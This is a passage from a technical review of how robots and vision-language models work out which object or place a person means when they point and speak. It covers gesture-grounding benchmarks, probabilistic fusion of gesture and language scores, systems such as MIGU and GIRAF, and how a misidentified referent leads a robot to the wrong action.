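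*Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (August 2026) separated the gesture from the scene and tested whether Qwen3-VL could identify which of 16 objects a speaker was referring to. From a video of the gesture alone, the version with 4 billion parameters was right 6.1% of the time and the version with 32 billion 6.3%, about the same as random guessing (6.25%). The larger model scored 19.1% from the speaker's words, and adding the gesture made no difference. The result shows that the model got nothing out of the gestures. But the objects were in a separate grid, so the model could not have found the answer by extending a line from the finger, and the test doesn't show whether it could do so when the object is in the same scene.

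*Beyond Language* proposes SV-CoT, a method that tells a model how to use the pointing hand. Qwen3-VL works out the hand's direction, follows an imaginary ray that way, lists the objects on the ray and checks them against the words. This raised the best score on real images from 70.1% to 81.8% without further training.

The ray may not be the main reason for the improvement. On the mixed images, SV-CoT beat the best ordinary model by 6.6 points when both had only the phrase, but by 2.7 points when both had only the box around the hand. If SV-CoT mainly helped the model follow the finger, we would expect the gain to be larger with the box. Working step by step may have helped just as much by making the model compare several candidates.

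Li, Zhong and colleagues reported the best result on EgoPoint-Ground in *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-4B to produce five internal representations before answering. The training pushes the first to encode where the fingertip is and which way it points, and the other four to encode what the target looks like. The model passed 87.8% of the time, close to the 90.9% for people.

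However, it passed only 45.8% of the time on a separate set of images with several similar-looking objects, so the high average is weak evidence that a robot could tell two white cups apart.

### Watching someone else point

A household robot usually sees the speaker from an observer's viewpoint. The standard test for this viewpoint is *YouRefIt* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), a set of 4,195 short clips of people in 432 indoor scenes. Crowd workers filmed themselves pointing at objects and naming or describing them for an imaginary person at the camera. After each clip, they tapped the object to confirm which one they had meant.

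Chen and colleagues' best model passed the 0.5 mark 40.5% of the time, compared with 85.8% for people. To see how much the gesture mattered, they erased the person from the images, filled in the background and trained two other models on the edited images. One model's score fell from 30.4% to 16.4% and the other's from 34.9% to 25.7%. These models clearly used the pointing person, but they could still find some objects from the words alone. The crowd workers had been asked to avoid ambiguity, so many of their phrases probably described the object well.

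Later systems gave the model more information about the pointing line. Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, argued that the Touch-Line Transformer's line from the eye to the fingertip fails when, for example, the person looks at the camera instead of the target. They trained one network with a separate map showing the line from the head through the fingertip, and another with a map showing the line from the wrist through the fingertip. CLIP, a third model that scores how well a picture matches a text, helped to choose between the two networks' answers.

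The combined system scored 65.4% in July 2025. A version without either line scored 60.1%. Adding only the head line raised this to 62.8%, while adding only the wrist line lowered it to 59.7%. The lines helped, but some of the gain came from using two networks and a separate check against the words. Replacing the narrow line with a cone of 15 or 30 degrees made the results worse, probably because the cone included more of the wrong objects.

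Eyiokur and colleagues' system sometimes chose an object that lay on the pointing line but at the wrong distance, which they blame on a lack of depth information. The same team added depth information in *A Multimodal Depth-Aware Method For Embodied Reference Understanding* (October 2025) and scored 67.6%, only 2.2 points more than before.

A year later, Qwen3.5-4B beat both specialised systems, scoring 69.6% on YouRefIt without being trained on that dataset. The training method from *Spatial Latent Reasoning* raised its score to 77.6%. The studies score results slightly differently, so small gaps mean little, but much of the progress since 2021 must have come from models that are better at recognising objects and understanding language.

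The trained Qwen3.5-4B still trails people mostly in choosing the right object, not in drawing the box around it. At a lenient pass mark of 0.25, which accepts a rough box, people scored 94.2% and the model 85.0%. At a strict 0.75, which requires a tight fit, they were about equal, at 53.3% and 54.1%.

Small objects remain especially difficult. CAPE scored 72.7% on large objects but 49.5% on objects that filled less than 0.48% of the image. A cup 10 cm across, seen from three metres away by a camera with a 60-degree view in each direction, fills less than 0.1%. Most objects that a robot sees from across a kitchen would usually fall below the 0.48% threshold.

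### Tests in three dimensions

Some newer datasets replace the flat image with a 3D scene. Ges3ViG (Mane and colleagues, 2025) adds computer-generated people to 3D scans of rooms, with instructions that match their gestures. The model has to find the object in the scan, so it has the depth information that CAPE lacked. But because the gestures are artificial, a model could learn the program's rule for pointing without learning how people point. Pointing3D avoids this problem by pairing images of real people with 3D scans. *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction* (December 2025) applies the same kind of task to human-robot interaction.

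For the tests with flat images, the highest scores are as follows:

| Test | Task | Viewpoint | Measure | Best without training on the task | Best with training on the task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPoint-Bench | Answer a question about the target | First-person | Correct answers | 62.7% (July 2026) | 78.3% (July 2026) | 95.9% |
| EgoPoint-Ground | Draw a box around the target | First-person | Overlap of at least 0.5 | 81.8% (2026, real images) | 87.8% (October 2026) | 91–92% |
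| YouRefIt | Draw a box around the target | Third-person | Overlap of at least 0.5 | 69.6% (October 2026) | 77.6% (October 2026) | 85.8% (2021) |

Even scores on the same dataset can be hard to compare. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without extra training, scored 68.8%, 58.9% and 49.8% in three studies that used images from EgoPoint-Ground. The studies used different selections of images, and only the first gave the model a box around the hand. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore come entirely from how the models were tested.

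### Missing examples or missing geometry?

These failures have two main explanations, which call for different remedies. If the models were trained on too few images of pointing hands, more labelled images should fix the problem, even if the labels don't mention lines or directions. If the models can't work out the geometry, more images will help less, and giving them the pointing line or the depth should help more. The difference between the remedies should be largest when the objects look alike, because then the model can't use appearance to identify the target.

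Models seem to neglect pointing gestures mostly because they lack training. In *Spatial Latent Reasoning*, Qwen3.5-4B scored 54.4% on EgoPoint-Ground when it could reason in text before answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on only images, phrases and correct boxes raised this to 83.9%. The full method, which also trained it on the finger's direction and the target's appearance, added only another 3.9 points.

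The same study found that ordinary fine-tuning did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B and added only 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. *PointVG-R* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 14 to 15 points from fine-tuning the same two models on related images. The first study's poor results were therefore probably due more to how the researchers ran the training than to a limit on what the models can learn without the geometry.

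Choosing between similar objects looks more like a problem of geometry. On the images with several lookalikes, the different versions of Qwen3.5-4B in *Spatial Latent Reasoning* passed this often:

| Training | Similar objects | Standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.6% | 83.9% |
| With finger direction | 30.2% | 84.4% |
| With target appearance | 39.6% | 85.6% |
| With both | 45.8% | 87.8% |

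After training on ordinary examples, the model did well on the standard test but was wrong more than half the time when objects looked alike. Training on direction helped only when combined with training on appearance, perhaps because the model has to identify both where the finger points and where each object begins and ends.

The evidence is limited, though. The percentages for similar objects are all consistent with a test set of 96 images. If that is its size, the gain from 39.6% to 45.8% is only six images. Labels for the fingertip and its direction are also extra training data, so this experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

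*PointVG-R*, from June 2026, gives geometry a smaller role. It trains a model to locate the hand, mark the finger, draw a ray and then box the target. In the last stage of training, rewarding the model only for the final box gave a pass rate of 79.2%. Adding a reward for locating the hand raised it to 83.3%, and adding rewards for the finger and the ray raised it to 83.6%. The ray reward barely changed how often the model found the target, but it made the boxes more precise. Every version had already learned to draw the ray in an earlier stage, so the comparison understates what the ray contributes. The steps don't help every model, and training InternVL-3.5 to write them out lowered its score from 63.2% to 56.5%.

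Choosing an object on the right line but at the wrong distance is the clearest example of an error caused by missing geometry. A single flat image gives only indirect clues to depth, such as size and overlap. The small gain from the depth-aware method is consistent with this explanation, since only some of the errors on YouRefIt are distance errors. A better test would score distance errors separately, with and without a depth camera.

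Proximal distraction may lead a model to pick the brown jacket because it has learned that the nearest object is usually right, or because it follows the finger at the wrong angle. Fine-tuning on simulated images corrected the jacket example, which favours the first explanation in that case. But the weak gains on basic properties in real images suggest that simulated examples don't remove this bias in general.

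Some errors may have neither cause. *GIVE* (2026), which adds a pointing ray to the input of a robot's control model, notes that pointing at different objects in a closely spaced group can look almost the same when the hand is far away. If two white cups almost touch, the difference may be smaller than the error in the person's own aim, in which case more images or better geometry would not help the robot.

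An experiment could separate the first two explanations. A simulator could render the same table twice, with the finger aimed at the left cup in one image and the right cup in the other, and a model would be asked to mark the cup the person means. A model that ignores the gesture would mark the same cup both times. A model that uses the gesture but gets the geometry wrong would change its answer when the finger moves, but would often mark the wrong place. EgoPoint-Bench's simulator could produce such pairs, but its current data can't be used to separate the explanations because each object appears in only one image.

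## Combining words, gesture and scene

A pointing hand often leaves a robot with two or three candidates, and so do the speaker's words, but only one might fit both. To find it, many systems score how well each candidate fits each clue, multiply each candidate's scores, and scale the results so that they sum to one.

### Multiplying the clues

For each candidate *h*, the calculation is:

belief(*h*) ∝ P(gesture | *h*) × language score(*h*) × prior(*h*)

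P(gesture | *h*), the likelihood of the gesture, is the probability that the hand would point this way if the speaker meant *h*. The language score measures how well the words fit *h*. The prior is how likely *h* was before the speaker said or did anything. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get the belief, the robot normalises the products by dividing each one by their total.

Suppose the fourth cup, at the back of the table, is green. The speaker points at the left white cup and says "put that white cup there". The robot's pointing line misses the left white cup by 4 degrees, the green cup by 5, the right white cup by 7 and the blue cup by 15. With equal priors and a cone with a spread of 10 degrees, the robot gets:

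| Cup | Gesture likelihood | Language score | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left white | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.415 | 0.50 |
| Right white | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.352 | 0.43 |
| Green | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.05 |
| Blue | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

Based on the gesture alone, the robot's belief would be 0.30 for the green cup and 0.32 for the left white cup. The words nearly rule out the green cup but don't distinguish between the two white ones, so the robot still can't determine which white cup to pick up.

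For about twenty years, robots have processed speech and pointing separately, then combined them. *Working with robots and objects* (Brooks and Breazeal, 2006) describes a system, used on two humanoid robots, that split an instruction into pointing gestures and object labels, then combined them to find the object.

*Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time* (Whitney, Eldon and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that combined words and gesture to estimate which object a speaker meant. It scored each object by its angle from the line along the speaker's forearm and by how likely people were to use each word for that object. The program updated its estimate 14 times a second. Between updates, it moved a little probability to the other objects so that it could follow a speaker who changed target.

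Thirteen people asked for objects from a set of four, placed about a foot apart on a table. At the end of a trial, the program's first choice was right 90.8% of the time when it used both words and gesture, 80.0% with gesture alone and 46.2% with words alone. Adding words to gesture raised accuracy by only about 11 points, partly because many people just said things like "hand me that". For one person, who relied on both equally, accuracy was 45.5% with gesture alone, 42.2% with words alone and 85.7% with both.

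A robot's prior expectation of what a person will ask for can also help. Whitney and colleagues simulated a kitchen with 70 ingredients and used 42,212 recipes to estimate which ingredient people need next. When a simulated gesture narrowed the choice to three ingredients without any speech, knowing the previous ingredient raised accuracy from 23.4% to 42.7%. When a clear spoken request accompanied the gesture, it raised accuracy only from 94.6% to 95.7%.

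### When confident words override a good gesture

Multiplication works well only if the scores are about as certain as they should be. Suppose the blue cup is wider than the others. The speaker points straight at it and says "that wide cup", but the speech recogniser hears "that white cup":

| Cup | Angle from line | Gesture likelihood | Language score | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (the one meant) | 2° | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
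| Left white | 15° | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Right white | 18° | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Green | 20° | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The gesture favours the blue cup over the left white one by 3 to 1, but the misheard word favours the white cup by 24 to 1. The robot therefore considers the wrong cup eight times as likely as the blue one. If the cone had a spread of 5 degrees instead of 10, the robot would choose the blue cup, with a probability of 0.75. The clue with the more extreme scores determines the choice, even if it is less reliable.

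Whitney and colleagues added "bull" to the words that could refer to a bowl because their speech recogniser sometimes returned "bull" when a person asked for a bowl.

One remedy is to give every cup a minimum language score. If a matching cup scores 0.8 and any other cup 0.2, the left white cup still leads the blue one, but only by 0.41 to 0.31. The robot can then use the narrow margin to detect that its choice is uncertain.

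Another remedy is to give language less weight by raising its score to a power below one. With a power of 0.3, the blue cup has the highest score, 0.40 to 0.34. But this also reduces the weight of words that the robot heard correctly. In the earlier example, it would raise the belief in the green cup from 0.05 to 0.20.

Normalising also removes a useful warning sign, the sum of the products before scaling. This sum is 0.83 when the words and gesture agree and 0.27 when they conflict. A low sum suggests that no candidate fits both clues, so a robot should check it before normalising.

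### When the clues are not independent

Multiplying the scores assumes that the clues are independent given the referent. That is, if the robot already knew which cup the speaker meant, the words would not help it predict where the hand would point. This assumption can fail in several ways.

People adjust their words to their gestures. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky, in *Generating a Novel Dataset of Multimodal Referring Expressions*, caution that people may use different language when they gesture. Whitney and colleagues found that most people were either completely vague, as in "hand me that thing", or completely clear, as in "hand me the silver spoon".

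People have to point carefully when they say only "that", but they can point loosely if they also describe the object. *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports a person asking a robot to open the drawer "on the second row and second column" while pointing vaguely towards it. A fixed cone around the pointing direction will be too wide for some instructions and too narrow for others, so a robot could use a narrow cone after "that" and a wide one after a full description.

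The robot may also count the gesture twice if a VLM computes the language score from an image that shows the pointing hand, because that score may already reflect the gesture. Suppose the gesture favours one cup by 3 to 1, which gives a belief of 0.75. If the VLM's score contains the same 3 to 1 preference, multiplying the two gives 9 to 1, or a belief of 0.90, without any new evidence. Covering the hand in the image before querying the VLM would prevent this.

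Repeated camera frames cause a similar problem. Whitney and colleagues used a very wide cone, with a spread of one radian (57 degrees), so each frame changed the belief only slightly. With each frame, an object 10 degrees off the line becomes about 1.5% less likely relative to one on the line, and after five seconds it is only about a third as likely.

This is reasonable if the errors vary randomly from frame to frame, but they may not. The body-tracking software in that study sometimes placed the person's skeleton slightly too high, so the line passed closer to the object behind the correct one. When an error repeats like this, more frames only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong object.

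### LEGS-POMDP

He and colleagues' system, LEGS-POMDP, combines the clues while the robot searches for an object. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is where the target is. The robot keeps a belief over locations on a grid and repeats these steps:

1. **Choose an action.** The robot can move, look, or declare that it has found the target. A planner simulates possible futures from the current belief. It gets a reward for finding the right object and pays a small cost for each move or look.
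2. **Score each location.** The visual score is highest near the centre of the camera's view and at a favourable distance. The gesture score is the soft cone, exp(−*θ*²/2*σ*²), around the average of several body lines. The language score is *ε*⁻ + (*ε*⁺ − *ε*⁻)*κ*, where *κ* runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. A location that doesn't match the words at all therefore still gets the minimum score, *ε*⁻.
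3. **Combine the scores.** The system adds their logarithms, each multiplied by a weight: log *Z* = *w*ᵥ log *P*ᵥ + *w*₉ log *P*₉ + *w*ₗ log *P*ₗ, for vision, gesture and language in that order. This is the same as raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results.
4. **Update the belief.** The system multiplies the old belief in each location by *Z* and normalises.

He and colleagues tested the system in five simulated environments of different sizes, some with ambiguous targets. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

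| Instruction | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Language and gesture | 89% ± 7% | 77 |
| Language only | 71% ± 6% | 96 |
| Gesture only | 62% ± 5% | 123 |
| None | 48% ± 13% | 162 |
| Wrong gesture | 17% ± 5% | 91 |
| Wrong language | 9% ± 6% | 96 |
| Conflicting language and gesture | 2% ± 1% | 59 |

Using both clues made searches shorter and more successful, but a wrong instruction was much worse than none. Searches with conflicting clues were the shortest, which suggests that the robot quickly reached high confidence in the wrong object and stopped searching. Minimum scores and weights weren't enough to prevent this.

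In another simulated test by He and colleagues, the robot stood still and looked ten times at a scene with five objects, including three identical red cups. They measured the entropy of the robot's belief, which is high when the probability is spread over many locations and low when it is concentrated on a few. Entropy fell by 60.8% with both language and gesture, 40.6% with gesture, 34.2% with language and 30.1% with vision alone. Language helped little because three cups fitted the same description. The robot could still have been wrong, because entropy measures only how certain it was.

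The simulated results probably overstate how well the system would work in a home. The simulator used neat formulas for gesture, language and vision, while real people and cameras make less predictable errors. On the real robot, He and colleagues only demonstrated the system. They acknowledge that it ignores the link between words like "that" and pointing.

### How MIGU builds its belief

Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, model the uncertainty of a gesture in more detail. Their system uses a colour image with depth and works as follows:

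1. **List the candidates.** A VLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the instruction and looks at the image. It draws boxes around objects or regions that could be the target and gives each a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Another model outlines each candidate, and the depth data turns the outline into a set of points in space.
2. **Find the expected direction.** For each point *x*, the system computes the direction from the fingertip to *x*, which is where the finger should point if the speaker meant that point.
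3. **Estimate the likely error.** People don't perceive a target's position exactly. Based on studies of human vision, the system assumes a typical error of 0.044 radians (2.5 degrees) in viewing direction and 4% in distance. It works out how far these errors would turn the finger and adds the error in measuring the hand. The result is a matrix *C*, which describes the size and shape of a cone that can be wider in one direction than another.
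4. **Score the gesture.** Let *z* be the difference between the observed and expected directions, measured along two perpendicular axes. The likelihood is *p*(*g* | *x*) = exp(−½ *z*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*z*) / (2π√|*C*|), where *g* is the observed direction.
5. **Multiply.** Each point's combined score is *q* = *p*(*g* | *x*) × *c*.
6. **Normalise.** The system keeps the highest *q* for each candidate and scales these so that they sum to one.

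If the error is the same in every direction, the formula in step 4 becomes exp(−*θ*²/2*σ*²) / (2π*σ*²). The numerator gives the familiar cone. The denominator lowers the scores of wide cones, which would otherwise fit almost any gesture.

The spread *σ* depends on where the target is, so a cone with a fixed angle can't fit both near and far targets. Suppose the fingertip is 60 cm from the eye, on the line to the target. For a target 90 cm from the eye, the error in viewing direction is about 4 cm sideways, which is 7.6 degrees as seen from the fingertip, 30 cm away. For a target 2.1 metres from the eye, the error is about 9 cm, or 3.5 degrees from the fingertip.

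The distance error has no effect in this example because it only moves the target along a line that already passes through the fingertip. It matters when someone points from the hip, because the lines from the eye and the finger then meet the target at different angles.

The system assumes a fixed, average offset between the eye and the hand, so it doesn't have to see the speaker's face. That offset will be wrong for some people and postures. The eye position affects only the width of the cone, whose centre follows the index finger, and the finger may not point quite where the person is aiming.

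Because the method scores individual points, it can handle "there" as well as "that". In one demonstration, a person showed a robot where to put a cup. Based on the gesture alone, the floor and places near a bin were likely targets, but the VLM rated a table more likely, and combining the two picked out an area on the table's left side. Keeping only the best point can bias the method towards large regions, which have more chances to contain a point close to the pointing line.

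### What each part of MIGU adds

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 100 real scenes with targets between 0.2 and 3 metres away. They also removed or replaced one part at a time:

| Version | Top-1 | Top-2 | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83% | 95% | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| No language score | 51% | 76% | 1.37 | 0.49 |
| No gesture geometry | 46% | 64% | 1.76 | 0.57 |
| Geometry: distance from pointing line | 76% | 89% | 2.91 | 0.40 |
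| Geometry: anything within 20 cm of the line | 74% | 90% | 2.88 | 0.36 |
| Geometry: cone with a spread of one radian | 58% | 83% | 1.63 | 0.51 |
| Language: VLM picks from marked objects | 77% | 85% | 3.49 | 0.41 |
| Language: VLM plus object detector | 60% | 76% | 5.08 | 0.47 |
| Language: VLM picks from a grid | 40% | 45% | 17.66 | 1.02 |
| Language: VLM refines its guesses in rounds | 42% | 49% | 14.67 | 0.93 |

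The last two columns measure the quality of the probabilities, and lower is better. The log score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the belief in the right target. A belief of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69 and a belief of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the log score heavily penalises confident mistakes. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the beliefs and the truth. It ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to 2 for complete certainty about a wrong target.

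Combining the clues helps, since neither was right much more than half the time on its own. But a bad language score can do more harm than having none, as it did with the misheard "white". Two of the replacement language methods brought accuracy below the 51% that the system reached without a language score.

The evidence for the detailed geometry is weaker. With 100 scenes, the margin of error on 83% is about 7 points, so the lead over the simpler distance rule's 76% could partly be luck. The log scores of 1.17 and 2.91 suggest that the full system less often assigns the right target a probability near zero, which is a more important advantage.

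The cone with a spread of one radian comes from Whitney and colleagues. Its 58% result probably understates how well their method works with repeated updates, because a cone that wide barely separates two neighbouring objects when it is applied only once.

The full system still seems to make a few extremely confident mistakes. The right target was among its first two choices in 95 scenes. Even if the probability it gave the target in those scenes was typically only 0.5, a log score of 1.17 means that the probability in the other five was typically below 1 in 10,000. In some of those five, the VLM probably never listed the right target, and gesture can't add a missing candidate to the list.

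Lu and colleagues assume that the target is one of the objects the system has detected. If the speaker means a cup hidden behind the kettle, normalising still divides all the probability among the visible cups. A robot could avoid this by including "something else" as a candidate.

The VLM's confidences are also uncalibrated. Lu and colleagues use them only as a relative guide, because calibrating them would take a very large dataset. Suppose a VLM gives the wrong cup a confidence of 0.9 and the correct cup 0.1, while the gesture favours the correct cup by 3 to 1. The robot chooses the wrong cup with a belief of 0.75. If the VLM is correct only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, the calibrated confidences would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would choose the correct cup with a belief of 0.67.

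The full system was more accurate than every other method in the test, including LEGS-POMDP and Lin and colleagues' system. Its log score was 22.5% lower than LEGS-POMDP's and its Brier score 60.3% lower. However, Lu and colleagues designed the test themselves, and it didn't require searching, which LEGS-POMDP was built for.

### Giving everything to one model

The alternative to explicit fusion is an end-to-end model. It takes in speech and images and directly produces an answer or a movement, so developers don't have to specify how to weigh a gesture against a word.

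Lin and colleagues' system, GIRAF, partly combines words, gesture and scene. It describes the gesture in text, for example as "pointing", and gives this description to a large language model (GPT-3.5) with the spoken words. The model interprets the gesture and writes a short program for the robot. If the program needs to find an object, the model lists the types of object that fit the words, and a fixed rule picks the object of those types closest to the line of the finger.

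The strength of this design is its flexibility. The same pointing finger can indicate an object in "pick up this water jug", a place in "put it over here" and a direction in "move a little bit this way". GIRAF planned the right action in 80.6% of 36 written scenarios covering many kinds of gesture. People had labelled the gestures in advance, so the scenarios tested GIRAF's reasoning but not its vision.

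Lin and colleagues also had 11 people ask a robot to open one of 64 drawers or fetch a tool. The success rate was over 70% higher than with a system that used only language.

GIRAF's weakness is that it uses words as a strict filter, which is the same as giving each object a language score of either 1 or 0. In one case, a person pointed at the leftmost screwdriver, but the vision system had mislabeled it, so the filter removed it and the robot chose the middle one. The gesture couldn't correct the mistake because multiplying any gesture score by a language score of 0 gives 0.

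Later systems feed gestures into vision-language-action models, which control the robot's movements directly. *GIVE* tested one called π0.5 with three objects, a peach, a mango and a carrot. After training on demonstrations, the robot moved towards the object the person was pointing at in this share of 30 trials:

- 46.7% with the ordinary camera image
- 56.7% with the joints of the hand drawn on the image
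- 70.0% with a line extending from the finger as well
- 86.7% with the line and a text description of the gesture and task

The end-to-end model did much better once a separate program had worked out the pointing line. In 20 trials, a vision-language model that had to name the target also improved, from 40% correct with the plain image to 90% with the line drawn on it. But the robot could still succeed when the line missed the object slightly, so the end-to-end model had learned to tolerate some error.

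*Point What You Mean* (2025) similarly draws a box around the target. The user or another program has already resolved the reference, so the model only has to act on it.

A robot can reach for the wrong object even when it is given an exact outline of the right one. *DeicticVLA* gave a robot model such an outline in simulation. The model succeeded about 95% of the time in familiar layouts. In a new layout with eight identical bowls, three of the four ways of presenting the outline raised success by less than 6 percentage points over giving no outline, and the model often reached for one of the other bowls. A red box around the target worked better, adding 11 to 16 points. On a real robot, clicking on the target led to success in all 12 trials with unfamiliar kinds of toys, compared with 16.7% of trials with spoken-style instructions.

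The best argument for end-to-end models is that they don't need the independence assumption. With enough examples, a model could learn that people point more carefully when they say "that" than when they describe the object in full. It could also learn from cues that no designer thought to score, such as a glance or a half-finished movement. It would need many recordings of people giving natural instructions, and He and colleagues note that these are hard to collect at scale.

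Explicit fusion needs less training data than an end-to-end model, and an engineer can see which clue caused an error and replace the component that handles it. It also assigns a probability to each possible object, so the robot can distinguish a clear choice from one where two white cups are almost equally likely. An end-to-end model produces much the same movements in either case, unless its designers train it to report its uncertainty.

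For now, a robot that must choose between similar objects should use a VLM to interpret the words and the scene, and a separate geometric calculation to work out where the hand is pointing. The strongest evidence is that removing the geometry from MIGU cut its accuracy from 83% to 46%, even though it used a recent VLM. An end-to-end model trained on enough natural pointing might do as well as the combined approach, but a fair test would need to give both the same VLM and the same scenes.

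## How a wrong referent becomes a wrong action

A robot that has chosen the wrong white cup can still reach for it without hitting anything, grip it firmly and carry it to the tray. The checks on its movements don't compare the cup with what the speaker meant, so they don't catch the mistake.

### When a planner receives the wrong object

In a robot built from separate parts, reference resolution gives the planner a fixed goal. The tabletop robot that Lu and colleagues used receives a formula such as near(cup 2, spot 5), meaning that cup 2 has to end up near spot 5. Their mobile robot picks up its target in three steps:

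1. It generates 12 possible grips and a range of places to stand.
2. It calculates which combinations let the arm reach the target, and rejects any that would cause a collision.
3. It drives to the best place, looks at the target again and plans the final movement.

These steps test whether the robot can pick up cup 2, so they can all succeed even when the speaker meant cup 1. The second look doesn't help, because the robot uses it only to plan the grip. The goal also leaves out the robot's belief that it chose the right cup, so the robot treats a choice made with a belief of 0.5 the same as one made with 0.99.

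A capable planner can make the mistake bigger. In one of Lu and colleagues' demonstrations, the planner planned for the robot to move a blocking bottle so that it could reach its target. If the target had been wrong, the robot would have moved two bottles that nobody wanted moved.

The advantage of this design is that the goal names the referent. An engineer can read "cup 2" in the log, and the robot could show the user its choice before it moves.

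### When there is no stated referent

An end-to-end model may never output which cup it has chosen, so often the only way to find out is to watch the arm. Some of these models may not choose an object at all.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Without instructions, the model π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the tasks (96.9% with them), and another model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 69.1%. The models had learned which task usually went with each scene and could often complete it without instructions.

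*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a test in which researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of the six models nearly always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training, even though another object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same and reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts. When the researchers changed the instruction instead, π0.5 and related models went to where the newly requested object had been during training. These models seem to use the words to look up a familiar place, not to find an object in the current image.

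Marking the target reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the real-robot trials in *DeicticVLA*, a robot given the outline of a block and the words "pick up this block" succeeded 33 times out of 56. When it failed, it tended to grasp a block that looked larger in its wrist camera. *DeicticVLA* doesn't count these wrong-block grasps separately, so some of the 23 failures may have been poor grasps of the right block.

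A robot with several cameras can also pick out different objects as the target in different views. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a robot that had to find a user's own belongings among similar objects. In about half of its real-world failures, the system had marked the right object in one camera's view and a different one in another's.

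### Picking up the wrong object

Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm, with instructions in words and no pointing. In each scene, they trained it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others, then gave each instruction ten times. In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and most of the training was on the middle one.

| Instruction | Went for the right object | Went for a wrong object | Completed the task with the wrong object |
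|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the left cup | 2 | 8 (middle cup) | 8 |
| Pick up the right cup | 3 | 7 (middle cup) | 7 |
| Pick up the can on the plate | 8 | 2 (can in the bowl) | 2 |
| Pick up the can in the bowl | 5 | 5 (can on the plate) | 4 |
| Move the cup and pour Sprite | 8 | 2 (Coke) | 1 |
| Move the cup and pour Fanta | 7 | 3 (Coke) | 2 |

For these six instructions, the robot completed the task in 24 of the 27 trials in which it went for the wrong object, but in only 22 of the 33 in which it went for the right one. It did better with the wrong objects, probably because it had practised more on most of them. A smooth, confident movement therefore doesn't show that the robot understood the instruction.

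The researchers chose this uneven training to bring out the problem, so a robot with more varied training would probably make fewer errors. They also tried a remedy that compares the model's planned movement with the one it would make without any words, and exaggerates the difference. It helped in most scenes, but the robot still went for the wrong white cup in 13 of 20 trials, down from 15.

In the pointing trials in *GIVE*, the plain π0.5 model moved towards the right object 14 times but grasped it only twice. With the pointing line and a text description added, it moved towards the right object 26 times and put it in the person's hand 24 times. Some of the remaining errors occurred when the hand was very far from the objects and the line fell between two of them. The improved system also identified the right object in 8 of 10 trials with one new user and 6 of 10 with another, compared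 with 1 and 0 for the plain model.

Studies disagree on how much of robots' overall failure comes from misunderstanding. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) sorted the instructions that two end-to-end models failed to carry out in simulation:

| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a relative position, such as "left of" | 47% | 50% |
| Picked another wrong object | 25% | 22% |
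| Reached the right target but moved too far or pushed too hard, for example | 23% | 22% |

In the simulated test, the models often measured positions in the camera image instead of on the table. By contrast, *Agentic Scene Policies* (2025) reports that the most common failures of π0.5 and a related model involved the gripper. For example, the robot would hover around the correct object without grasping it. The results may differ because the simulated test used new instructions in familiar scenes, where the models had already practised the movements.

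*Point What You Mean* gives clearer evidence that the reference itself can cause the failure. On real-robot tasks that are hard to describe in words, models given only text succeeded 25% of the time, while the version given a box around the target succeeded 95%. So the robot could do most of these tasks once it had the right target.

### Going to the wrong place

A small error in position matters little for "that chair", because the robot only has to pick the right chair. If two chairs stand 1.5 metres apart, an estimate that is 20 cm off still falls much closer to the right one. The robot then measures that chair's position with its camera, which removes the 20 cm error.

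When someone says "put it there", the robot has no object it can use to correct its estimate of the location, so it puts the cup 20 cm from where the speaker wanted it. If that spot is on an open newspaper, the planner will still accept it, because the newspaper is flat, within reach and free of obstacles.

Wiping and cleaning have the same problem over a larger area. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives the example of asking a robot to clean "this messy area", an area with no clear boundary. A robot could correctly find the centre and still clear away papers at the edge that the speaker wanted to keep.

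A robot can also go to the wrong place because it misunderstands the purpose of a gesture. People giving directions often point at a landmark rather than the destination. *GesNavi* (Jain, Misu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early dataset on this problem, with 3,100 written instructions for navigating a simulated Tokyo neighbourhood. Annotators imagined pointing at one object to explain the way to another, and drew a box around each. The landmark was a person in 1,350 cases.

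Suppose someone points at a pedestrian and says "stop at the bench behind that man". A robot that takes whatever is pointed at as its destination would drive towards the man. Even a robot that understands the sentence could go wrong if the man walks away before it looks for him. These cases are hypothetical, since Jain and colleagues tested no navigation system and their data contain no failure rate.

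### Using the wrong part, or acting when it shouldn't

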